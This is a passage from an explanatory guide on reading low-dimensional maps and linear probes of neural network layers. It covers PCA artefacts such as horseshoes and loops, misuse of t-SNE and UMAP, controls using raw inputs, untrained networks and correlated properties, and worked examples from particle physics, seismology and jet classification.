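| First component | −1.17 | −0.94 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Second component | 0.55 | 0.14 | −0.38 | −0.62 | −0.38 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The points form a U. The first component accounts for 63 per cent of the variance and rises with speed. The second accounts for 17 per cent and is high for both slow and fast balls.

The path bends because each increase in speed changes a different unit, so every step is at right angles to all the others. If θ runs from nearly 0 to nearly 180 degrees along the sequence, the first component is exactly proportional to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second component is a quadratic function of the first. The layer encodes only speed, although the second component could be mistaken for another learned quantity, such as how unusual a speed is.

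In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) placed points evenly along a line and replaced each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which is accurate for near neighbours but levels off for distant ones. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs coordinates from a table of distances. It produced a horseshoe instead of the line it would have recovered from the exact distances. Distances in a hidden layer can also level off, as they did for the flattened vectors of the ball's position.

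Diaconis and colleagues found the same pattern in 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. Their map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. According to their model, the order of the members along each curve reflects their political position, while the curvature comes from the mapping method.

A random walk can produce a smooth arc in a PCA plot. In a space with many dimensions, each step of the walk is almost at right angles to the earlier ones. For a long walk, the first two principal components hold about 61 and 15 per cent of the variance, and plotting them gives the arc. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, applies this to networks in which each layer adds its result to a running total. If the activations follow a random walk from layer to layer, an orderly PCA plot is not evidence of a pattern in how the network processes its inputs.

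Full rings appear when the data have no preferred position. If units are arranged around a circle and the covariance between two units depends only on the distance between them, a sine wave and a cosine wave of the same frequency are both eigenvectors with equal variance. When that pair has the largest variance, a bump of activity that appears at random positions traces a ring on the map. Park (2024) derived the corresponding result for physical systems on a regular grid in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, where the principal components are related to waves on the grid. The ring reflects a symmetry of the data, so PCA of the raw input may show it too.

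Delays between units create loops in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of neurons that all produce the same brief signal z(t), each with its own small delay or advance τᵢ. The response of neuron i is approximately

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

PCA therefore finds one component shaped like the signal and another shaped like its slope, and plotting one against the other turns a single event into a closed loop. For a bell-shaped signal z = exp(−t²/2), the pair (z, z′) starts near (0, 0), passes through (0.61, 0.61), (1, 0) and (0.61, −0.61), and returns to (0, 0).

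Some methods turn such delays into more convincing circles. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* describes a test of jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations, on simulated neurons that each responded 1 millisecond after the previous one. Once the wave of responses started at 50 milliseconds in half of the conditions and at 200 in the other half, jPCA produced circles, which were evidence only that the neurons had responded in sequence.

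*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's demonstration that PCA produces waves from signals that are smooth in time or space, even if nothing in them oscillates. Shinn called these waves "phantom oscillations". Since most physical signals are smooth, very different datasets can have nearly the same principal components.

The first check on an apparent ring is whether its ends meet in the full layer. In the six-unit example, the slowest and fastest clips are √6 (about 2.45) apart, the largest distance between any two clips, so the ends do not meet. In a genuine ring, like the one Joseph and colleagues found for direction of motion, inputs at 1 and 359 degrees should be near neighbours. For a loop in time, the researcher can shift each unit's response so that all the peaks coincide, then repeat the PCA. If the loop collapses to a line,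 it came from the delays between the units.

### Why researchers keep misreading maps

Warnings about t-SNE and UMAP have been available for years. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers from data visualisation, a field whose researchers might be expected to know these methods well. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and 44 per cent gave no reason for choosing their method.

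The review counted a paper as misusing a method if it drew conclusions about structure that the method does not aim to preserve, such as using t-SNE to compare the distances between clusters. t-SNE had the most misuses, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. Even for PCA and multidimensional scaling, the rate was around 50 per cent. These figures depend on judgement, because two people had to infer the purpose of many of the maps. The review also ignored settings such as perplexity, which almost none of the papers reported.

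One task they examined was judging how well coloured classes separate, which is the purpose of many overlays. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP can show whether classes mix but exaggerate the distance between them. They also rate both methods as suitable for finding outliers, partly because people did this well in a user study. That rating conflicts with the proof and the fraud example from Bergam and colleagues, so looking for outliers in the full layer is safer than looking in the map.

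Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand until the map looked attractive or easy to interpret, and four of them did not understand what the settings did. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations and two had asked ChatGPT. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to anything less familiar.

Eight specialists in dimensionality reduction gave other reasons. Five blamed the convenience of well-maintained t-SNE and UMAP software, since alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people prefer pictures with clear clusters. Jeon and colleagues recommend deciding what the map is for, choosing a method and a quality score to match, tuning the settings by that score, and marking the points the map places badly. For an overlay, the quality score should not use q.

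### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists, who often use t-SNE or UMAP to display cells according to the activity of thousands of genes, have argued most openly about the value of these maps. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that the resulting shapes are arbitrary. They trained a network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any chosen outline while preserving the distances between cells as well as possible. On three datasets, maps in shapes such as an elephant or a flower preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

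Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agreed that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but objected to judging them by that measure. They instead scored how well a map preserves each cell's neighbours and separates known cell types, and concluded from those scores that the maps can provide relevant biological information.

The two positions are largely compatible. The elephant is good evidence against drawing conclusions from a map's outline or the distances between its clusters. It is weak evidence against an overlay used only to show that neighbouring inputs share a value of q, because preserving neighbours is a different goal from preserving distances.

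### Symptoms and checks

| What the map shows | Possible error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps between clusters on t-SNE or UMAP | The method has enlarged small gaps | Calculate the silhouette score from the full activation vectors |
| Clusters that change with the seed or the sample | The distances are nearly equal, or there are too few inputs | Plot a histogram of the distances and map random points from a single cloud of the same size |
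| A continuous quantity split into patches | The method has broken up a gradient | Compare with PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps, and look for inputs in the layer that bridge the gap |
| No outliers | The method has pulled them in | Colour the map by distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the layer |
| One shapeless mass | Central points have drawn the clusters together, or t-SNE has missed them | Remove inputs that are neighbours of very many others, and sort the table of similarities by cluster |
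| No trace of q on a PCA map | A direction with little variance carries q | Correlate q with every component, then fit a formula to the full vectors |
| A U or an open ring | PCA has bent a simple sequence | Measure the distance between the two ends in the layer, and plot the second component against the square of the first |
| A loop in time | The units respond one after another | Line up their peaks and repeat the PCA |

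## Controls for structure that training did not create

Even an accurate map of a layer can lead to a false conclusion about learning. The raw inputs may already have been ordered by q, or the architecture may have produced the order before training. Training may also have organised the layer by the training target, or by another property correlated with q. To separate these explanations, a researcher repeats the analysis on the raw inputs, on an untrained network, on a network trained for another target, and on inputs matched for the correlated property. Each control should use the same score and settings as the original analysis.

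### The raw inputs

The raw-input control does not use a network. The researcher treats each input as a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a clip, and scores these lists in the same way as a layer's activations. If the nearest-neighbour score for speed is 0.80 on the pixels and 0.82 in a hidden layer, most of the ordering by speed was already in the pixels.

The choice of inputs has a large effect on this baseline. *CALIPER* (2026) compares pretrained image and video encoders on a simulated pushing task, first in a clean scene and then with added nuisance variation. Its baselines include the differences between video frames, which need no network, and a vision transformer with random weights. With 75 training episodes, the scores were:

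| | Clean scene | With nuisances |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 0.931 | 0.405 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.876 | 0.716 |
| R3M | 0.862 | 0.143 |
| Frame differences | 0.833 | 0.595 |
| Transformer with random weights | 0.741 | 0.017 |

In the clean scene, a transformer with random weights scored within 0.19 of the best encoder. In the scene with nuisances, it scored almost zero, and only V-JEPA 2 beat the frame differences. Raw pixels scored 0.334 there, far above the random transformer, so neither control can replace the other. *CALIPER* suggests checking whether raw pixels, random features and the best model all score within a few hundredths of one another. If they do, the score depends on the scene and not on the encoder.

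In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied SynFlowNet, a network that designs drug-like molecules. Molecules have no pixels, so the baseline combined counts of atoms, rings and similar features with standard chemical fingerprints. They removed any count that defined the property they wanted to predict. For example, they defined flexibility as the number of rotatable bonds divided by ten, so a baseline that included that count would have predicted flexibility perfectly.

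### Why random weights produce order

An untrained control has the same architecture as the trained network, with random weights drawn in the same way as the trained network's starting weights. Random weights preserve much of the inputs' geometry. Suppose a layer computes m weighted sums of an input, using independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 1/m. For two inputs x and y, the expected squared difference in each sum is ‖x − y‖²/m, so the expected squared distance between the two sets of sums is ‖x − y‖², the same as between the inputs. If the weights are normally distributed and m is 512, the actual squared distance typically differs from this by about 6 per cent. Neighbouring inputs therefore tend to stay neighbours, although the nonlinear steps that follow distort the distances.

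The architecture can also create order that the raw inputs lack. Suppose a network receives a particle track as a set of points, computes several weighted sums at each point, and keeps only the largest value of each sum across the points. If one sum happens to be the horizontal position x and another is −x, the two largest values add up to max(x) − min(x), which is the horizontal length of the track. Tracks of equal horizontal length give the same total even when their raw coordinates differ.

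A S and colleagues found that they could predict all eleven properties they tested essentially as well from an untrained copy of SynFlowNet as from the trained network. For drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other. They concluded that the information came from the architecture and the way the inputs describe each atom.

An untrained network can reflect some physical quantities much more strongly than others. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, studied networks trained on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow and looked for directions in a layer that change little as each flow develops. In an untrained network, one such direction already had an absolute correlation of 0.948 with energy, because energy is half the mean square of the velocities in the input. For enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, the best correlation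 was 0.38 in an untrained network, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 in autoencoders trained to reproduce the flow. In these networks, order by enstrophy is therefore much better evidence of learning than order by energy, which would be very weak evidence.

A pair of maps can exaggerate the effect of training. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, puts two t-SNE maps of cat and car photographs side by side. The map from an untrained network has no visible structure, and the one from the trained network has two clumps. But a point's nearest neighbour on the map was in the same class about 62 per cent of the time before training and 78 per cent after. If the classes are the same size, chance is about 50 per cent, so 12 of the trained network's 28 percentage points above chance were already present before training.

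The apparent benefit of training also depends on the method used to read the layer. *RigidBench* (2026) compares Wan, a video-generation model, with a copy whose main network has random weights. A linear formula recovered position with an R² of 0.388 from the random copy and 0.709 from the trained model. A small nonlinear network scored 0.769 and 0.878, which reduced the advantage of training from 0.32 to 0.11. The random copy kept Wan's trained video compressor, and a nonlinear method could already extract much of the position information from the compressed video. This control therefore measures only what training added to the main network.

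The comparison needs more than one untrained network, because each set of random weights gives a slightly different score. If training had no effect on the score, a trained network would still beat five untrained ones one time in six. With 19 untrained networks, that falls to one in 20. The extra networks take little compute because they need no training.

### Particle tracks: how much did training add?

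Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) applied the untrained control to real nuclear physics data in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*. A time projection chamber (TPC) is a gas-filled detector in which charged particles release electrons along their paths. The electrons drift to a plate, and their positions, arrival times and charge give a three-dimensional picture of each event. The data came from four experiments on two quite different detectors.

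They compared two architectures that each produce a vector of 512 numbers for each event. The first, a ResNet with 21.4 million parameters, applies small filters to neighbouring points, so it can respond to local shapes. The second, based on an earlier design called PointNet, has 83,840 parameters. It processes each point separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature, much as in the track-length example above.

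The team trained some encoders to distinguish protons from alpha particles in decays of magnesium-20, and others to separate oxygen-16 events with up to two tracks from those with three to five. They then froze the encoders and fitted a new linear classifier for each of four tasks. The two magnesium tasks involved telling apart two proton energies and one alpha-particle energy. In the oxygen task, the classifier sorted events into three groups by number of tracks, and in the boron-10 task it separated three tracks from four. The naive baseline always chose the most common class. These are the mean accuracies over five runs:

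| Task | Encoder | Naive | Random weights | Trained on magnesium-20 | Trained on oxygen-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium-20 | PointNet | 0.543 | 0.998 | 0.9999 | 0.9994 |
| Magnesium-20 | ResNet | 0.543 | 0.911 | 0.978 | 0.945 |
| Magnesium-21 | PointNet | 0.563 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Magnesium-21 | ResNet | 0.563 | 0.852 | 0.951 | 0.879 |
| Oxygen-16 | PointNet | 0.482 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.835 |
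| Oxygen-16 | ResNet | 0.482 | 0.601 | 0.696 | 0.701 |
| Boron-10 | PointNet | 0.517 | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.899 |
| Boron-10 | ResNet | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.627 |

On magnesium-20, PointNet with random weights achieved more than 99 per cent of the trained network's improvement over the naive baseline. This is probably because physicists had assigned the labels from each particle's range and energy, and a network that keeps the largest value of each feature can pick up a track's length and charge without training. Training still cut the error rate from about 0.2 per cent to 0.01 per cent. When the untrained network is already close to perfect, it helps to report the remaining errors as well as the accuracy.

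Wheeler and colleagues report that random weights gave a larger gain in macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) than training did in all 16 comparisons with a linear classifier. Random weights also gave the larger gain in accuracy in 14 of the 16. The exceptions were the two boron-10 comparisons with the ResNet, where the random encoder performed at chance and training supplied nearly all the improvement.

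The two measures disagree there because macro-F1 gives the naive baseline a low score. A classifier that always predicts one of two equally common classes scores 0.67 for that class and 0 for the other, an average of about 0.33. Random guessing scores about 0.5. The random ResNet's rise from 0.34 to 0.51 on boron-10 therefore shows that its classifier predicted both classes, but isn't evidence that it could distinguish them.

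The boron-10 task also shows why the control needs the same architecture as the trained network. With random weights, PointNet reached 0.872 and the ResNet reached 0.521. Comparing a trained ResNet with an untrained PointNet would make training look harmful.

The team also drew PCA maps of some layers. For the oxygen events, the random ResNet packed most points into a small region, while the random PointNet spread them out with the classes already visible. Training on oxygen made the events with few tracks stand out more in both networks' maps. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that similar classification scores do not imply similar geometry. The clearest case is PointNet on magnesium-21, which scored 0.996 with random weights and 0.992 after training on oxygen. The random version's map had broad regions for each class, but the trained version's points formed one continuous sheet. A change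 in a map's shape is therefore not evidence that the layer has gained information about q.

### Earthquake waves: hidden distance and unfair scaling

A network may still have access to a quantity that was left out of its inputs. *Convergent representations of elastic-wave structure emerge across deliberately distinct seismic training routes* (Yu, Cai and Liu, 2026) used frozen earthquake networks to predict how fast seismic waves of different periods travel between two stations. Each input was a waveform made by correlating the background noise at the two stations, which approximates the signal that would travel from one to the other. The networks did not receive the distance between the stations, but waves take longer to cover longer distances, and every waveform started from the same zero time. The average arrival time of the energy therefore tracked distance, with a rank correlation of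 0.91 in the training data and 0.88 in the test data.

They then compared SeismicXM, a network pretrained on several earthquake tasks, with copies that had random weights. In each case, they averaged the predictions of several small networks fitted to the frozen activations:

| Comparison | Reduction in mean error (km/s) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained instead of random weights | 0.0024 | 0.00004 to 0.0048 |
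| The same, after first predicting speed from distance | 0.0024 | −0.0001 to 0.0052 |
| Pretrained weights instead of the median speed at each period | −0.0031 | −0.0058 to −0.0004 |

Pretraining reduced the error from 0.0561 to 0.0538 kilometres per second, or about 4 per cent, and the interval for this reduction barely excluded zero. After accounting for distance, the estimated gain was the same size, but the interval included zero. Predicting the median speed from the training data gave a smaller error than either version of the network. With PNSN, a smaller network trained to detect arriving waves, the pretrained weights gave worse predictions than random weights.

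The intervals come from resampling stations. For a single fitted network instead of an average of several, the gain for SeismicXM was 0.0027, with an interval of 0.0005 to 0.0050. When Yu and colleagues resampled pairs of stations instead, the interval narrowed to 0.0022 to 0.0032, which overstates the certainty because pairs that share a station are not independent.

A second experiment shows how scaling can put the untrained network at a disadvantage. The task was to separate usable from unusable receiver functions, which are earthquake records processed to bring out the structure beneath a station. When the classifier used the mean and maximum of PNSN's activations over time, without standardisation, the balanced accuracy (the mean of the two classes' accuracies) was 0.805 for the pretrained network and 0.713 for random ones, a gain of 0.092 (interval 0.051 to 0.131). After standardisation,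 the scores were 0.816 and 0.817, a difference of −0.001 (interval −0.030 to 0.027). Pretraining had no clear advantage in any of the four standardised cases, which covered two networks and two ways of turning activations into a vector.

Scaling can make a comparison of maps unfair. If the trained layer looks well organised and the untrained one does not, the researcher should standardise both and compare them again before attributing the difference to training.

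### Untrained vision networks

Some structure does depend heavily on training. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined how 162 vision networks represent the similarity of 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each network's similarities down into 50 dimensions, such as one that groups animals together, and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and unrelated dimensions score close to 0.

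The dimensions of trained networks averaged 0.196. When the team scored three controls against the trained networks, random noise scored 0.030, raw pixels 0.031, and untrained versions of 79 architectures 0.047. The dimensions that trained networks share are therefore mostly absent from the pixels and the untrained networks. The untrained networks were also worse at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Their accuracy was 0.352, compared with 0.438 for trained networks and 0.333 for guessing.

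When Mahner and colleagues compared the untrained networks with one another, however, the average was 0.223, slightly above the figure for trained networks. Untrained networks share plenty of structure, but it differs from the structure that training produces. Similar maps from two networks with different architectures are therefore not, on their own, evidence that either network has learned anything.

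### Networks trained for another target

If q is clearer in maps of the trained network than in maps of an untrained one, training mattered, but this comparison doesn't show which part of it did. Almost any task may teach a network to respond to edges, shapes or movement, and q may become easier to see as a side effect. To test this, the researcher trains the same architecture on the same inputs to predict a target that has little to do with q.

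Modgil tested whether a network learns fluid physics by predicting how a flow will develop. The network predicted three of the tested quantities better than an untrained one did: enstrophy, the number of vortices, and how sharply the swirling varies from place to place. A second network trained on flows that started the same but changed according to artificial rules instead of fluid dynamics. It predicted all three quantities significantly better than the first network did. A third network, which saw only single frames and never any motion, also did better than the first on all three. Learning to predict real flow therefore does not explain why these quantities were readable.

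The particle-track results allow a rougher comparison of the same kind. On the magnesium-20 task, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 0.911 to 0.978 after training on magnesium, and to 0.945 after training to count oxygen tracks. Training on a different target and a different detector therefore gave about half the gain. On the oxygen task, training on magnesium gave about 95 per cent of the gain from training on oxygen. The control is imperfect because the training events differed as well as the target, and there were 14 times as many magnesium events as oxygen events.

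### Holding a correlated property fixed

Neither raw inputs nor an untrained network can rule out a rival property that the network did learn. Suppose a layer contains only the target t, and q has a correlation of 0.9 with t. If both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, we can write

q = 0.9t + 0.436e

where e also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to t. The layer contains nothing about e, yet its activation has a correlation of 0.9 with q. With many inputs and five neighbours, the nearest-neighbour score for q would be 1 − 0.19 × (1 + 1/5), or about 0.77, and an overlay of q would show a clear gradient. Among inputs with the same t, however, the activation is constant while q still varies, so the correlation vanishes.

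In practice, few inputs have exactly the same t, and layers contain noise. Partial correlation estimates what remains between an activation a and q once t is held fixed:

r(a,q | t) = [r(a,q) − r(a,t)·r(q,t)] / √([1 − r(a,t)²]·[1 − r(q,t)²])

Suppose the activation has a correlation of 0.99 with t and the rest of it is noise. Its correlation with q is then 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so the numerator and the partial correlation are both zero. If the correlation with q were 0.93 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.63. The two layers would look almost the same on a map coloured by q, but only the second contains information about q beyond what t provides.

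For a whole layer, the researcher can predict q from t, subtract the prediction, and colour the map by the remainder. The same remainder can be used in the nearest-neighbour score. In the example, this remainder is 0.436e, and a layer that contains only t would score no better than chance. Modgil similarly removed the effect of time, separately for each type of starting flow. Many properties of a decaying flow fall as it ages, so without this correction a network could appear to track them when it encoded only how late each frame was.

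Partial correlation removes only straight-line relationships. Matching avoids this limit: the researcher selects inputs within a narrow band of t and remakes the map from them. The band must be very narrow when the correlation is high. In the example, a band half a standard deviation wide still leaves a correlation of about 0.29 between t and q, and narrowing it to a tenth of a standard deviation reduces the correlation to about 0.06. To use all the data, the researcher can divide the inputs into many such bands and shuffle q only within each band in the permutation test.

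These corrections also require an accurate measurement of the rival quantity, t. Suppose the layer follows the true t exactly, but the measured t has a correlation of only 0.95 with the true t. Holding the measured t fixed then leaves a partial correlation of 0.54 between the layer and q, even though the layer contains only t. A similar problem arises when t is the training target, because the last layers follow the network's prediction of t, including its errors. Holding that prediction fixed as well makes the test stricter.

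## Comparing the map with a trained probe

A coloured map shows whether inputs with similar values of q lie close together. Researchers usually use a separate test, a probe, to find out whether a simple formula can calculate q from the activations. The map and the probe can give different results, and the difference often helps to explain how a layer represents q.

### Fitting a probe

A linear probe predicts q as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, q̂ = w·a + b. If a layer has more activations than there are training inputs, many sets of weights usually fit those inputs perfectly, and most of them predict new inputs badly. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights. It minimises

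Σ(qᵢ − w·aᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A is the centred table of activations, y lists the centred values of q and I is the identity matrix, the best weights are w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy. The researcher should standardise the activations first. A layer that holds v/1000 instead of a ball's speed v needs a weight of 1,000 to recover it, and the penalty would discourage such a weight.

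The six rolling-ball clips used earlier to illustrate the scores had activations of 0, 1, 3, 7, 8 and 10 and speeds of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 metres per second. With λ = 0, a probe fitted to the first five gives q̂ = 0.58a + 1.20, which predicts 6.99 for the sixth. The sixth clip's two nearest neighbours gave a prediction of only 5.5. Unlike a probe, a nearest-neighbour score cannot extrapolate along a trend, because the average of the neighbours' speeds cannot exceed the highest of them.

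Researchers usually score a probe by its R² on held-out inputs. The formula is the same as for the nearest-neighbour score, with the probe's predictions in place of the neighbours' averages, so the two scores are directly comparable. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the inputs into five parts and holds out each in turn. The researcher must choose λ without using the held-out part.

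Angles need two probes, one for the sine and one for the cosine. If eight directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the best weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates explains only 65 per cent of the variance of the angle in degrees. It predicts 112.5 degrees for a ball moving at 0 degrees. The sine and cosine probes recover every direction exactly, and the arctangent function converts their predictions back into an angle.

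A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, q̂ = v·φ(Wa + c) + b, where φ replaces negative values with zero. If it scores much higher than the linear probe, q can be recovered from the network layer being probed, but not linearly.

### When the probe computes the quantity itself

Suppose a layer holds only a ball's horizontal and vertical velocities, and the balls move equally often in all directions. No weighted sum of the two velocities explains any of the variance in speed, but a nonlinear probe can learn to square them, add the squares and take the square root. The probe would then explain nearly all of that variance, even though the network never calculated the speed. With enough hidden units and training clips, a probe could even find the ball in the raw pixels.

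In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

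For the rolling balls, a researcher could give each of the 56 combinations of speed and direction a random number, train the probe on five of the seven starting points and test it on the other two. Linear probes can also fail this test, because 1,024 weights may be enough to fit 56 arbitrary numbers.

The researcher can limit the probe's freedom by using fewer hidden units, a larger λ or only the leading principal components. Plotting R² against the size of the probe is more informative than choosing one limit, because it shows how much computation the probe needs to recover q.

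Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested another measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. The sender transmits the first few labels in full, trains a probe on them, uses its predictions to compress the next batch, and repeats. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. For 500 metals and 500 insulators, the labels take 1,000 bits without a probe. If the probe needs 100 labels before it can give every correct answer a probability of 0.9, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it needs 500 labels, the total is 576 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but q is easier to extract in the first.

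Recent physics studies often use simpler checks. *RigidBench* compared linear and nonlinear probes, and several studies used encoders with random weights. A random encoder also controls for the probe's own capability, because both networks are tested with equally capable probes. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, fitted their probes to random vectors instead, and R² stayed between −0.016 and 0. This rules out some faults in the scoring, but random vectors contain no information about the inputs, so even a probe capable of computing q from the inputs would fail on them. Random labels or an untrained network would have been a stricter control.

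### Four combinations of map and probe

| Map | Linear probe | Likely explanation | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by q | Succeeds | q varies steadily along a direction with much of the variance | Geometric organisation and linear readability |
| Disordered | Succeeds | q lies in directions with little variance | Linear readability |
| Ordered by q | Fails | q follows a curved or broken path | Geometric organisation |
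| Disordered | Fails | The layer lacks q, or holds it in a form that neither method detects | None |

Even when the map and the probe both recover the quantity, the controls for raw inputs, untrained networks and correlated properties are still needed. A quantity that was already obvious in the pixels can produce a misleading result with a probe as easily as with a map.

If the map is disordered but the probe succeeds, q may still be important to the network, because later layers can give a large weight to a direction with little variance.

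If the map is ordered but the linear probe fails, the layer may encode the quantity nonlinearly. Suppose slow, medium and fast clips form tight groups at activations of 0, 2 and 1. Each clip's neighbours share its speed, so the nearest-neighbour score is close to 1, but a linear probe explains only 25 per cent of the variance in speed. A nonlinear probe should succeed. A curve on the map does not always mean that a linear probe will fail. PCA bent the six threshold units into a U, but they still allow a perfect linear probe because the number of active units rises by one with each step in speed.

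If neither the map nor the probe finds q, that is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode it. The probe may have had too few training inputs, or q may need to be expressed in a different form, as when an early layer encodes speed but not horizontal velocity. The choice of time step can also matter. In a recurrent network that Mammen and colleagues trained on vehicle trajectories, the R² for a car's starting position fell from 0.982 at step 10 to 0.131 at step 99, while the R² for its final position rose from 0.475 to 1.000.

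A probe tests only the quantity the researcher chose, whereas a map can suggest quantities nobody had considered. A probe trained on the digit labels would not have tested for the split by background brightness in the house-number map. A PCA map can also reveal a few unusual inputs that hardly change R². Recolouring the same points by a rival quantity can show that two apparently separate gradients run in the same direction. Once the map has suggested a subgroup or a rival quantity, researchers can use a probe to test it on new inputs.

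### Jets at the Large Hadron Collider

A quark or gluon thrown out of a collision produces a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Physicists train networks to identify what started each jet. They already have many formulas that describe a jet's shape, which makes jets a useful test case for probing.

Cheng (2019), in *Interpretability Study on Deep Learning for Jet Physics at the Large Hadron Collider*, trained networks of the same type on three tasks. Two were to distinguish jets from W bosons or top quarks from ordinary jets, and the third was to distinguish quarks from gluons. Linear regression on the final jet vector gave these values of R²:

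| Quantity | W or ordinary | Top or ordinary | Quark or gluon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Width | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Number of particles | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Concentration of momentum in a few particles | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| τ₂/τ₁, a test for two separate streams | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The pattern fits the physics, since gluons radiate more than quarks and produce more particles. But the tasks used different jets as well as different training targets, and R² depends on how widely q varies. A probe whose errors have variance 20 scores 0.80 if q has variance 100, but only 0.55 if q has variance 44. Top jets are usually much heavier than ordinary ones, so a wider spread of masses may account for part of the higher score. Testing all three networks on the same jets would have settled whether it does.

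The low scores for τ₂/τ₁ are also ambiguous. In the W task, τ₁ and τ₂ each scored 0.67, and a network could divide one by the other in a later step, which a linear probe cannot do. Cheng also probed other architectures on the top-quark task and found lower scores, including values near zero in one layer of an image network.

Khot, Neubauer and Roy (2023), in *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, examined principal components instead of training a probe. Their network summed a vector over the particles in each jet, and the first principal component of this sum correlated with jet mass at 0.82 for ordinary jets and 0.64 for top jets. Calculating the correlation separately for each class was a good control, because a difference in mass between the classes cannot create a correlation within one class. However, the first component also correlated strongly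 with the number of particles, so mass was not the only possible interpretation.

Both correlations rose to nearly 0.9 in a modified network that also received information about pairs of particles, including the mass of each pair. If the particles' own masses are negligible, the square of the jet's mass is the sum of the squared pair masses, so the new inputs made the jet's mass much easier to calculate.

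A later study separated such rivals more carefully. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2025), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, applied PCA to the 64-number jet vectors of a quark–gluon classifier. The first component had a correlation of about 0.95 with the number of particles. They then removed from the jet's width the part that the number of particles explained linearly. For a measure of how evenly the particles share the momentum, they removed the parts that both the number of particles and the corrected width explained. The table gives the sizes of the correlations, calculated from their values for the information shared by two Gaussian variables, −½ log(1 − ρ²):

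| Quantity and component | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Width, first component | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Width, second component | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Momentum sharing, first component | 0.86 | Below 0.1 |
| Momentum sharing, third component | 0.31 | 0.64 |

An overlay of width on the first component would have shown a clear gradient that came mostly from the number of particles. After the correction, width matched the second component much better. The best match for the third component was a combination of several formulas built to fit it, so its physical meaning is less clear.

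The fifth component correlated with the share of energy carried by charged particles, and a two-component map would have missed it. A new classifier needed all five components to match the original network's AUC of 0.902. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random quark jet above a random gluon jet. A classifier given seven known quantities, including this energy share, reached 0.884, so those quantities did not account for everything the network had learned.

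Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification*, combined the map and the probe. They trained a second network to compress each 64-number vector to two numbers, z₁ and z₂. From these two numbers, one branch predicts whether the jet came from a quark or a gluon, and another predicts eight physical quantities. At each point on the map, they found the direction in which the class prediction changes fastest, using the Fisher information matrix:

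Fᵢⱼ(z) = Σₖ p(k|z) · ∂ᵢ log p(k|z) · ∂ⱼ log p(k|z)

Here p(k|z) is the predicted probability of class k at the point z, and ∂ᵢ is the rate of change along zᵢ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction. They then measured how fast each predicted quantity changes along this direction, in standardised units, and coloured the point by the quantity that changes fastest.

The number of particles dominated most of the map, but width or the sharing of momentum changed fastest in some regions. An overlay of any one quantity would not show where each matters most for telling the classes apart. In a three-way version, the τ₂/τ₁ ratio dominated the border between Z-boson jets and quark or gluon jets, while τ₃/τ₂ dominated the border between Z-boson and top jets. This matches the two streams expected from a Z boson and the three from a top quark.

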